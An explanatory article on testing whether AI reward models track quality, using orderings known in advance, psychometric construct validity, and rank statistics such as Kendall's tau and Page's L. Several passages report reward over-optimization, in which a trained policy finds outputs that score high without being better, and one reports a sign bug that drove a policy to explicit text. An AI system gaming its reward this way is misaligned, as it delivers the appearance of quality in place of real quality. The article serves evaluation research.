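# Validating reward models with known orderings they should respect

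## What does a reward model measure, and why is agreement with labels not enough?

A reward model is a function that assigns a numerical score to an AI system's output, with higher scores meant to indicate better outputs. Developers use reward models when they want qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness in a chatbot or good judgement in a self-driving car. Training pushes the system towards outputs that score high, so whether the outputs get better depends on whether the score tracks quality. Many tasks have no answer key to check the score against. One remedy is to score cases whose order people already know on other grounds, such as a crash and a safe stop, and check whether the scores match that order. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement.

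### From comparisons to scores

The best-documented reward models, those for language models, take a prompt and a response and return one number. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes this number as a proxy for human preference. To build a reward model, engineers usually start from an existing language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word.

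Reward models learn their scores from human judgments, but people are poor at giving consistent marks on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed this in early experiments and asked for comparisons instead, which became the usual practice. A labeller says which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, and training finds scores that would explain these choices.

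The link between scores and choices is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses. The chance that a labeller prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, e^−1.5 is about 0.22, and the predicted chance that A wins is 1/1.22, or 82%. If the labeller chose A, the training loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice) is 0.20. If the labeller chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the two scores closer together. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

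The formula assumes that every response has a fixed true value, that each labeller perceives this value with some personal bias, and that the difference between a labeller's biases on the two responses being compared follows a logistic distribution (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*). The first assumption matters most for what follows, because it lets us treat labels as noisy readings of a true value.

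Some developers skip this training and use an LLM judge, a language model prompted with the question, one or more answers, and instructions for assessing them. The judge returns a verdict or a score, and developers can use the judge wherever they would use a trained reward model.

### How developers check the score and use it

The standard check is pairwise accuracy. Researchers set aside some human comparisons, have the reward model score both responses in each pair, and count how often the human's choice gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, reported 72.4% for labellers whose choices were used in training and 69.6% for other labellers. More recent figures vary considerably by subject. In *DualEval* (2026), the accuracy of two reward models ranged from 57% (the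 weaker model on coding) to 88% (the stronger model on mathematics).

A reward model's agreement with human labels has a ceiling well below 100%, because people disagree. The training labellers in Ouyang et al. agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate, even a scorer that always picked the majority's favourite would match an individual labeller at most about 84% of the time.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, and order is all that matters in best-of-n sampling, a common use of reward models. The system generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of four responses scored 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, of which the system keeps the first. It would have made the same choice if the scores were 70, 3, 5 and 2. Sun and colleagues state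 the general principle that a reward model used to pick the best response needs to be right only up to a transformation that preserves order.

Choosing among many responses is harder than choosing between two. If a reward model ranks a good answer above any given bad one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will rank the good answer above three bad ones only 73% of the time. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly, mostly with sets of one right and three wrong responses, where guessing scores 25%. The highest-scoring trained reward model averaged 84 points out of 100 over six domains, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, averaged 79.5. The top reward model did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, where it scored 66.

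The other main use of reward models is reinforcement learning. The policy (the AI system in training) produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. The size of the gaps between scores matters here as well as their order, because a response that scores far above average changes the policy more than one that scores slightly above it. Accuracy on pairs measures only the order, and Malik and colleagues warn that the reward model with the highest benchmark score will not necessarily produce a good policy.

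Both uses search for high scores, and a harder search finds more outputs whose scores overstate their quality. Over-optimization means pushing the reward model's score past the point where true quality stops rising or starts to fall. The score keeps rising throughout, so over-optimization can't be detected from the score alone.

### What the labels contain

In all of these accuracy figures, a reward model counts as right when it matches the reference label. That is harmless in arithmetic, where anyone can check the label. Lambert gives a contrasting example in which the reader must choose the better of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and there is no fact to look up. Judging research plans, essays and personal advice is closer to judging the poems than to checking arithmetic, and these are the tasks where developers most need a learned score.

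In an early example, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons for each task. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time on news and 96% of the time on Reddit. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, doing so 98% of the time on news. A baseline that copied only the first three sentences also beat the human summaries on 89% of news articles.

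The labellers' preference for copied text had some basis, because copied sentences tend to be true. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's news summaries themselves, they found 29 accurate, against 19 of 30 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy does not explain why people preferred copies to the human-written summaries. The researchers suspected that labellers were rushing, since copying is quick to spot and a labeller who looks mainly for it can get through more work. A reward model trained on those choices could score well on held-out choices by the same labellers and still have learned to reward copying rather than good summaries. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of labellers who had trained it.

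Haste is one of several known sources of distortion in labels. Lambert lists biases toward long answers, certain formatting, strong openings and responses that flatter the labeler's own views. Collecting more labels does not remove these biases, because the errors are in the same direction.

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (earlier titled *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question whether the responses people give in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are preferences at all. They argue that this question comes before the one researchers have long debated, which is how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that the same person may give an unrelated answer months later.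 Psychologists have shown that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question's wording brings to mind.

The paper derives four kinds of label from this literature. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it, and carries no information about values. A constructed preference is real in the moment but shifts with context. A measurement artifact comes from the procedure, for example when a labeller misreads the task. The fourth kind is a genuine preference, and the training procedure treats every label as one.

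The evidence comes from two public datasets in which people rated material from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same labeller sometimes rated nearly identical exchanges more than once, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 such pairs. One person rated a greeting and a stock friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, labellers rated how harmful a request was. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to nearly the same request in different words. When the researchers excluded the least consistent labellers, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

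Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labelling errors average out only if they have no direction, and the errors in their data do have one: the less consistent half of the labellers rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. This is their reply to the defence that the errors are just noise, which enough labels or a better statistical model would remove. The finding is weaker than it looks, because consistent labellers aren't necessarily right, and part of the link between consistency and severity may come from the top of the scale, where someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will be consistent automatically.

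These ratings also differ from the comparisons on which most reward models train. Someone whose ratings fluctuate by 20 points may still pick the better of two responses every time, and researchers began asking for comparisons because absolute ratings were inconsistent. The paper acknowledges that people probably do hold stable preferences where one response is clearly better, and it does not settle whether filtering labellers would improve a reward model. The case against labels is therefore strongest for close calls and questions of value. This doesn't justify discarding labels everywhere, but agreement with them is not proof that a score measures quality.

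Even flawless labels would leave much of a reward model's behavior undetermined, because they cover so few of the responses a policy might produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if every rejected response in the training data is obviously bad, the reward model may learn about format and miss subtle falsehood. High agreement with benchmark labels also doesn't rule out large differences between models or bias against groups of people. Christian and colleagues took ten reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a leading accuracy benchmark, and had each score every entry in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. They found that the rankings differed markedly, even between models from the same developer, and that the models gave systematically lower scores to words for certain groups, including Black people and Jews.

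### Orderings known in advance

Another kind of evidence doesn't require anyone to judge a close call. Someone with a possibly faulty bathroom scale and no reference weights can weigh themselves, then do it again while holding a full suitcase. If the second reading is lower, they know the scale is faulty, even without knowing their true weight.

A known ordering is a ranking of conditions or outputs by quality that we can justify without using the instrument under test. For a reward model, the ordering might compare a sound piece of advice with the same advice after a crucial step has been deleted. We can judge the second version worse because we know what was deleted, so we don't need to score either version. Psychologists would call this a test of construct validity, which is whether a score measures what it is supposed to.

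Ghafouri and colleagues applied the same test to people. They judged that in four of their pairs of similar requests, one request was plainly more harmful than the other. Labellers rated the milder request more than 15 points above the worse one in 31 of 392 cases, or 8%. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, 29% of paired ratings were more than 15 points apart. The two figures count different kinds of error, but they fit the concession that human judgement is more consistent when the difference is plain, and known orderings are drawn from such cases.

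An inversion occurs when a reward model scores the lower-ranked of two items above the higher-ranked one. In one experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward overnight, which inverted every pair with different scores. The sign of the penalty that normally keeps a policy near ordinary language was also reversed, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and by morning the policy produced only explicit text, whatever the prompt. Scoring one innocuous sentence and one explicit one would have exposed the fault, but only if someone checked the score that reached the training algorithm, because the reward model itself was working as intended.

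## What did psychometrics learn from groups already known to differ?

Long before anyone trained a reward model, psychologists had to defend test scores that they couldn't check against an answer key. A school can check a multiple-choice spelling test by dictating the same words and counting the mistakes, but there is no equivalent check for a test of anxiety or attitudes to religion. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what evidence developers should gather before publishing a test, and coined the term "construct validity" for one kind. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of the committee's members, explained the idea and how to apply it.

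Psychologists already had methods for the simpler cases, where everyone accepts a standard for checking the test. If a test should forecast success in a job, researchers can correlate its scores with that outcome, which psychologists call a criterion. If it should cover a syllabus, they can check that the questions sample the syllabus fairly. Construct validation is for attributes that have no such standard. Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate and expect test performance to reflect. For a reward model, the construct is the quality of an output.

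### When the criterion is no better than the test

Without a definitive standard, researchers can check a test against an expert's judgment. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a researcher who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain drawing are compulsively rigid, and who compares the test with a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid because, though easy-going on the whole, he leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, and the test and the psychiatrist's rating are both fallible measures of the same trait, so the disagreement does not show that the test is wrong.

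Human labels play the same role for a reward model. If labels are the criterion, every disagreement counts as the model's error, so the comparison can never show that the model is better than the labels.

People sometimes come to trust a measure more than the judgments that first justified it. They originally told hot from cold by touch, and first took the mercury thermometer seriously because it roughly agreed with touch. It proved more consistent, since different observers read the same value from it and samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat. Today nobody would use touch to correct a thermometer. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar history in intelligence testing, where Binet's scale was first accepted because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers complained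 that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would look for the explanation in the child's study habits or the teachers' judgment.

In both histories, evidence from outside the original judgments justified the change. Without it, there would have been no more reason to trust the test than the teachers.

### Church members, patients and schoolchildren

The first method on Cronbach and Meehl's list is comparing groups. If our understanding of an attribute leads us to expect two groups to differ, we can give both groups the test. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave did this with a scale for measuring attitudes toward the church, and found that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. Attendance is an imperfect sign of attitude, since some people attend to please a parent and some believers are too ill to go. But Cronbach and Meehl write that a failure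 to find any difference "would have seriously challenged the test".

Passing this check therefore proves little, although failing it is serious. A quiz on hymn titles would probably separate the same two groups without measuring anyone's attitude. Psychologists now call this approach the known-groups method. Hattie and Cooksey wrote in 1984 that a valid test must be able to discriminate between groups that should differ in theory. This condition is necessary for validity, but an unknown number of invalid tests would also meet it.

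More groups make the check harder to pass by luck. Cronbach and Meehl describe a hypothetical test of proneness to anxiety on which average scores fall across four groups, in this order:

1. people with a diagnosis of anxiety state
2. people with reactive depression
3. people without a diagnosis
4. people with psychopathic personality

This is an early example of a known ordering with more than two levels. A worthless test has an even chance of putting two groups in the predicted order, but only about a 4% chance with four groups, because four groups can be ordered in 24 ways.

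A test of general disturbance would rank the undiagnosed group lowest, below all three groups of patients. Here that group comes third, above the patients with psychopathic personality, because psychiatrists associated that diagnosis with unusually little anxiety. Scores that match a well-chosen ordering can therefore count against a particular rival explanation as well as against chance. However, the ordering is only as sound as the diagnoses and theory behind it. The example is also invented, so it illustrates the reasoning but isn't evidence for any real test.

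Cronbach and Meehl also expect only a coarse match between scores and groups, and regard too close a match as a sign that the test is partly invalid. Their example is intelligence testing, where developers first select items that children pass more often as they get older, because older children can do more. Yet an item that correlated .95 with age in an elementary school "would surely be suspect". Age would account for about 90% of the variation in that item (.95 squared), leaving only 10% for all the differences between children of the same age. Asking children which grade they are in would produce a similar correlation and reveal almost nothing about their intelligence.

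How closely scores should match a known ordering depends on whether the groups overlap in the attribute being measured. A crash and a safe stop don't overlap in quality, so a reward model for driving should score every safe stop above every crash. Expert and novice work do overlap, because novices sometimes do better work than experts. If a reward model scored every expert's work above every novice's, it might be responding to signs of the author's status, such as technical vocabulary. Researchers have to decide how much overlap to expect before they see the scores, or perfect separation will look like a success even where the groups should overlap.

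### Changing the attribute on purpose

Existing groups differ in many ways. Church members may be older than other people, or live in different places, and any of these differences might affect a score. Researchers can instead test people, intervene, and test them again. Cronbach and Meehl consider this more powerful than retesting people after whatever they happened to experience in between. In their most drastic example, after brain surgery, patients did worse on Porteus's maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus argued that the mazes were the better measure of the ability to plan. His argument depends on the assumption that the surgery damaged planning, since damage to attention or hand control might also have lowered the maze scores.

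Interventions can also expose a weakness in a test. Researchers have given people the same questionnaire with instructions either to tell the truth or to make a good impression on an employer. If the scores differ widely, they are a limited guide to a person's typical behaviour.

Coaching is the intervention most like what happens to a reward model. Suppose pupils practise for an intelligence test and their scores rise. Cronbach and Meehl, using a distinction from Gulliksen, treat the rise as evidence that the test measures intellectual functioning if the pupils also do better intellectual work in school, but as evidence against this if they have only become better at taking the test.

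Reinforcement learning is like coaching a pupil for a test, with the policy as the pupil and the reward model as the test. Over-optimization is Gulliksen's bad case, in which practice no longer improves the work. To distinguish this from the good case, Gulliksen needed a third measurement, the pupils' performance in school. Developers likewise need a measure of quality that training did not target.

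Coaching also limits what a check on existing groups can establish. The people who filled in Thurstone and Chave's scale had little reason to appear more devout than they were, but applicants for a parish job might have had plenty. So a scale could separate church members from non-members in a survey and still fail as a hiring test.

### A network of expected relations

In Cronbach and Meehl's scheme, any single comparison is weak evidence. A construct gets its meaning from a set of expected relations, or laws, which they call a nomological network. Some laws link the construct to observable things, and others link it to other constructs. Researchers derive predictions from the network and check them against scores.

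Scores on the hypothetical anxiety test correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That alone doesn't show that the test measures anxiety. It might measure something else, such as academic ambition, because students who care most about marks may also sweat most. Further studies then find that scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .55 with loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Scores barely correlate with social class, vocational aims or values, though they should if the test measured academic ambition. The falling averages across the four groups are one more piece of evidence that the test measures anxiety.

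Correct predictions about very different groups are stronger evidence that a test is valid than correct predictions about similar ones. Psychologists built one scale of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, by testing hospital patients whom doctors had diagnosed as asocial and amoral. Later studies found raised scores among Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high-school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible. These groups have no obvious behaviour in common, but clinicians who knew the scale could have predicted each result, and it is hard to think of another single explanation for all of them.

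By the same reasoning, ten known orderings that all come from deleting a sentence from a piece of advice are little more than one test. A reward model that scores longer answers higher would pass all ten. Orderings that differ in subject, in the kind of fault and in how researchers produced them would be much harder to satisfy by accident.

The network also has to be explicit enough for other people to accept or reject. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two researchers, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault while the other includes hidden hostility. The same evidence may convince the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. People can dispute essay quality in the same way, and an ordering of essays will convince only those who share the standard behind it. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the study design may be at fault,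 so an inversion alone does not show that a reward model is bad.

### Telling the trait from the method

Two measurements can agree because people took them the same way rather than because they reflect the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed separating these sources of agreement by measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. Measurements of one trait by different methods should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree more than measurements of different traits do (discriminant evidence).

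Much of the published data that Campbell and Fiske examined failed this test. In a study from 1934, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between .63 and .78, but ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated only between .10 and .16. The word-association test's unreliability accounts for part of the gap, but it would still have allowed a correlation of up to about .48 for courtesy, where the actual figure was .13. The children seem to have based all four ratings on a general opinion of each classmate, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect.

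A test can fail by correlating too highly with tests meant to measure something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence, with subtests on memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. These subtests correlated between .23 and .31 with each other but between .29 and .48 with subtests of ordinary mental alertness, so they gave no evidence of a separate social ability.

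Campbell and Fiske also place reliability and validity on one scale, with reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons are similar methods, so their agreement is closer to reliability than to validity.

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, a known-groups difference is convergent evidence, because group membership acts as a second, rough measure of the attribute. The statistician Martin Bland notes that researchers often call this discriminant validity, since the questionnaire discriminates between groups. He was discussing a questionnaire that separated people with heart failure from people without it by their quality of life. In Campbell and Fiske's sense, discriminant evidence would come from two groups that differ only in something irrelevant and get the same scores. Anyone who tests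 a reward model needs both comparisons.

### Does the attribute have to cause the score?

Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, reports that no definition of validity satisfies every side in the debate. The official American testing standards define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for a proposed use. This definition follows Cronbach and Meehl, who held that researchers validate a way of drawing inferences from a test rather than the test itself.

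Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject that approach and propose a shorter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They conclude that researchers validating a test should study the process by which the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

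The two views disagree about the hymn quiz. In many towns, people who know hymns would also tend to go to church, donate to it and have a favourable attitude towards it, so the quiz would fit much of the network around that attitude. But someone who lost their faith would still know the hymns, so on the causal view the quiz does not measure the attitude, however many correlations it has.

Defenders of the network can reply that it also includes predictions about change, which the quiz would fail. Cronbach and Meehl recommended inducing change and watching how people arrive at their answers, so the two views can lead to the same experiments. They differ on how far other evidence can substitute for those experiments. Under the network view, researchers can claim a degree of validity by accumulating group differences and correlations. Under the causal definition, such results count only as clues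 to what produces the score.

The two views require different things of a known-groups check. On the network view, researchers need a stated theory that predicts the order, along with a variety of other predictions. On the causal view, they must also show that the difference in quality changed the score, ideally by changing the quality themselves and holding everything else fixed. Psychologists could rarely do that with a person's religious convictions. It is comparatively easy with a reward model, because researchers can rewrite a response and score it again as often as they like.

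The condition that the attribute exists is harder to meet. Temperature exists, but the quality of a research plan may be several attributes that readers weigh differently. Cronbach and Meehl could tolerate this, and admitted that psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was. Someone who strictly followed Borsboom and colleagues would first have to say what quality is, or test for something narrower, such as whether a plan's steps would work.

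### The same ideas in machine learning

Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary to computing in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019). They observe that computer scientists mainly check how well a model predicts data it has not seen, while social scientists also ask whether a measurement means what its users think it means. Pairwise accuracy on held-out labels tests prediction.

One framework divides construct validity into seven aspects, from whether scores look plausible to what happens when people use them. Hypothesis validity, the extent to which scores support substantive hypotheses about the construct, is the closest to a known-groups check. For example, people of lower socioeconomic status tend to have worse health, so a measure of status should show this pattern. Income would mostly show it, with exceptions such as students from wealthy families, who have low incomes but good health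 care.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss a model used in American hospitals that in effect failed a check against groups known to differ. The model was meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care, and it used future costs as a proxy for need. Black Americans have worse health on average, so we would expect many of the selected patients to be Black. In an analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, only 18% were. That share is hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of all the patients were Black, but the researchers also found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. The cause was unequal access to care, which had made past spending a poor guide to need. More accurate predictions of cost would not have corrected this. Jacobs and Wallach treat the pattern as a failure of discriminant validity, because the score partly measured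 access to care.

They also warn that agreement with a measure nobody has properly validated gives false confidence. Two models that predict crime from arrest records will agree and make the same mistakes about who commits crimes.

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) criticize early studies for defending LLM judges mainly with convergent evidence. The studies correlated the judges' scores with human ratings, although those ratings often had vague criteria and inconsistent procedures. In SummEval, a popular benchmark, people rated summaries from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, looking at five summaries together. Studies that tested LLM judges against those ratings asked the judges for scores from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, or for a choice between two summaries, and one gave the judge no definition of fluency. These mismatches make the correlations hard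 to interpret, but they don't show that the judges rank summaries badly.

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that LLM judges confuse separate criteria, including fluency and relevance, much as the schoolchildren confused courtesy with honesty. A known ordering could test for this without any human ratings. Researchers could damage the grammar of two sentences in a good summary while leaving every fact in place. The judge's fluency score should then fall while its relevance score hardly changes.

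## How is a known ordering turned into a test with numbers?

Damaging one summary and checking whether its score falls is a known-groups check on a single text. To learn about a reward model in general, researchers need many such texts, a rule for counting inversions, and an idea of what result a good model would get. Most of the work comes before scoring, and statistical analysis cannot correct mistakes made then.

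### Preparing the outputs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model can judge practical advice. The developer must first decide which quality the scores should reflect, because the friendliest, clearest and safest answers may be different. In this example, that quality, or construct, is whether someone who follows the instructions would finish the job safely.

One prompt is "How do I change a flat tyre?" The developer writes a correct answer (level 4), then makes a copy with the jack placed under the bumper (level 3). Another copy keeps that error and has the driver leave the parking brake off (level 2). The last copy keeps both errors and has the driver leave the wheel nuts finger-tight (level 1). Each answer contains every error in the answer above it plus one more, so the developer never has to decide whether a misplaced jack is worse than loose nuts. Each error replaces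 a correct instruction, which keeps the answers about the same length, so a model can't pass just by scoring longer answers higher.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) used ladders of this kind to test LLM judges. Each of its ten tasks had a checklist of five requirements, and each answer met every requirement that the answer below it met, plus at least one more.

The developer must be able to defend the order without using the reward model's scores. *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (2026) tests an automatic measure of complexity on 4,238 scenarios, which a language model wrote under instructions to make them simple, moderate or complex. The researchers similarly grouped the scenarios by those instructions rather than by the measure's own scores, which would have made the groups' scores differ by definition.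 Still, a scenario may not turn out as complex as instructed, and the researchers left for later a comparison with how long people take over the decisions or how often they make mistakes.

It therefore helps to audit the ladders before using them. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) studied whether language models' preferences are coherent, using ladders of seven increasingly attractive statements. They had another language model, GPT-5.5, check 146 ladders by comparing every pair of statements in both orders, looking for steps that the intended property did not justify, and sorting the seven shuffled statements. They kept the 100 ladders that passed all three tests, all of which GPT-5.5 had sorted exactly as intended.

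An audit like this removes badly written ladders, but also sound ones that the auditing model misjudges. If the model under test makes the same mistakes, the surviving ladders will make it look better than it is. That bias would raise measured coherence, whereas Ajayi and colleagues found less coherence than earlier work had suggested. It would falsely reassure a developer hoping to approve a reward model, who should have people do the audit, or at least an unrelated model.

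Every prompt needs an answer at every level of the ordering. If the good answers were about tyres and the bad ones about tax, a difference in scores might come from the subject rather than the quality.

The model then scores the answers blind, with no label, file name or position that reveals the level. This is simple for a trained reward model, which scores one response at a time. Developers often give LLM judges several answers at once, and *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) points out that a judge's verdict on the fifth item in a batch may then depend on its verdict on the fourth. Researchers can avoid this by scoring each answer in a separate call, or reduce it by shuffling the batch.

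A judge that compares two answers directly should get each pair in both orders. Usami and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, in both orders on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. It chose the same position both times for 58 of the pairs.

### Must every pair follow the order?

Every inversion on the tyre ladder is an error, because each answer is worse than the one above it in one respect and better in none. An ordering of groups that overlap in quality, such as experts and novices, holds only on average.

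Average complexity scores can follow the known ordering even when some individual scenarios don't. The scores averaged 16 for simple scenarios, 30 for moderate ones and 43 for complex ones. Differences that large, over so many scenarios, can't be due to chance. But the scores varied widely within each group. If they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen moderate scenario would score above a randomly chosen complex one about 19% of the time. Some of those inversions may be errors in the measure, and others may be scenarios that came out less complex than intended, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

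Researchers can read each inverted pair and look for the cause if the ordering holds for every pair. If it holds only on average, a single inversion means little, and they have to test the overall trend and work out how many inversions to expect.

Clear-cut orderings are also useful as a quick entry test. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), each LLM judge had to score 30 items written for the test, half clearly good and half clearly bad, before the main study. A judge failed if it inverted any pair or tied more than one. The researchers added the allowance for one tie after Claude Haiku 4.5 tied a pair. They disclosed the change and checked that no other judge passed because of it. Researchers should write down the pass mark and their rule for ties before they see the results, because a pass mark is easy to loosen afterward.

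### One prompt, four scores

Suppose the reward model gives the four tyre answers scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, from level 1 to level 4. Of the six pairs, five are in the right order and one is inverted, because the answer with two errors (0.5) scored higher than the answer with one error (0.4). The inversion rate is the share of ordered pairs that are inverted, which here is 1/6, or about 17%.

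Kendall's tau puts the same information on a scale from −1 (every pair inverted) to 1 (none inverted). It is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number inverted, divided by the total number of pairs. In this example, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice the inversion rate.

Page's L is designed for several prompts with the same set of levels. For each prompt, researchers rank the scores from lowest to highest, multiply each rank by its level number, and add up the results. The tyre scores have ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4, so

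L = (1 × 1) + (2 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (4 × 4) = 29

L is 30 for a perfect order and 20 for a complete reversal. If the scores were unrelated to the levels, the average rank at each level would be 2.5, and L would average 2.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), or 25.

An L of 29 on one prompt is weak evidence. Four of the 24 possible orders of four answers give 29 or more, so a model that scored at random would do this well one time in six. Adding L over many prompts makes the test more powerful. If ten prompts each gave 29, the total would be 290, whereas random scoring would average 250 with a standard deviation of about 9.

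The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is for groups of separate items, such as essays by different people on different subjects. Researchers compare every item in a lower group with every item in a higher group. The test statistic, J, is the number of pairs in the expected order, with each tie counting as half. With one answer at each level, as in the tyre example, J is 5 out of a possible 6.

| Statistic | Tyre example | Average by chance | Perfect order |
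|---|---|---|---|
| Inversion rate | 17% | 50% | 0% |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Page's L | 29 | 25 | 30 |
| Jonckheere–Terpstra J | 5 | 3 | 6 |

The two trend tests can disagree when there are several prompts. For example, a reward model might score the four answers to one prompt 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the answers to another 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Both prompts' answers are in perfect order, so Page's L reaches its maximum of 60. J is only 18 out of 24, because the worst answer to the second prompt outscores the best answer to the first. Training on comparisons between responses to the same prompt does not make scores comparable across prompts, so Page's test is better whenever every prompt has an answer at every level.

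Both tests measure how unlikely the result would be by chance, not how good the model is. Given a few thousand prompts, a reward model that inverted 40% of pairs would easily pass either test, so researchers should report the inversion rate alongside any p-value.

Ajayi and colleagues used a much harsher standard, under which a ladder passes only if the results never fall from one step to the next. In their example, a model chooses the seven statements on a ladder over a fixed alternative at rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90. It fails because the rate falls from 0.50 to 0.48, although 20 of the 21 pairs are in order. GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning switched on, passed on 74% of such curves, which is about the pass rate of a model that gets each of the six steps right 95% of the time, independently. Pass rates for whole ladders are hard to compare unless the ladders have the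 same number of steps.

### Ties and uncertainty

A model can avoid inversions by giving everything the same score. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared LLM judges with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. When Llama-3.3-70B gave two responses different scores, it agreed with the worker's order 63% of the time, which was about the median for all the judges. But it gave different scores to only 5% of the pairs that workers had rated differently. With ties counted as half right, its accuracy was 51%.

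Usami and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave another model, Qwen2.5-32B, stricter instructions. It stopped preferring one of two equally good answers, which it had done in 26% of calls. But it also picked the better of two answers that differed by one requirement only 50% of the time, down from 94%, because it now rated many of those pairs as ties. Leaving ties out of the score would have hidden this drop, so researchers should count them as half right or as misses and report how many there were.

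The inversion rate also needs a range of uncertainty, because it might change with different prompts. The usual way to estimate this range is the bootstrap. If the check used 50 prompts, the bootstrap draws 50 at random from that list, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the inversion rate. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results give the range.

Each draw must take a whole prompt with all its answers. Suppose 50 prompts with four answers each yield 300 pairs, of which 30 are inverted. If the 300 pairs were independent, the standard error of the 10% inversion rate would be 1.7 percentage points. But the 30 inversions may come from just five prompts, with all six pairs inverted in each. That is effectively five failures in 50 prompts, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Drawing whole prompts accounts for this clustering.

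### When agreement is too high

If the ordering holds only on average, even a perfect reward model will disagree with it sometimes, and we can calculate how often. Let *a* be the share of pairs in which the item from the higher group really is better, and let *p* be the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better item the higher score. The model and the ordering agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent and there are no ties, the expected agreement is

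*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose experts produce the better work in 80% of expert–novice pairs, so *a* is 0.8. A perfect reward model would then agree with the ordering on 80% of pairs, so the best possible inversion rate would be 20%. A model that is right 90% of the time would agree on 74%, and one that guesses would agree on 50%. If *a* were 0.5, every model would agree on 50%, and the check would be useless.

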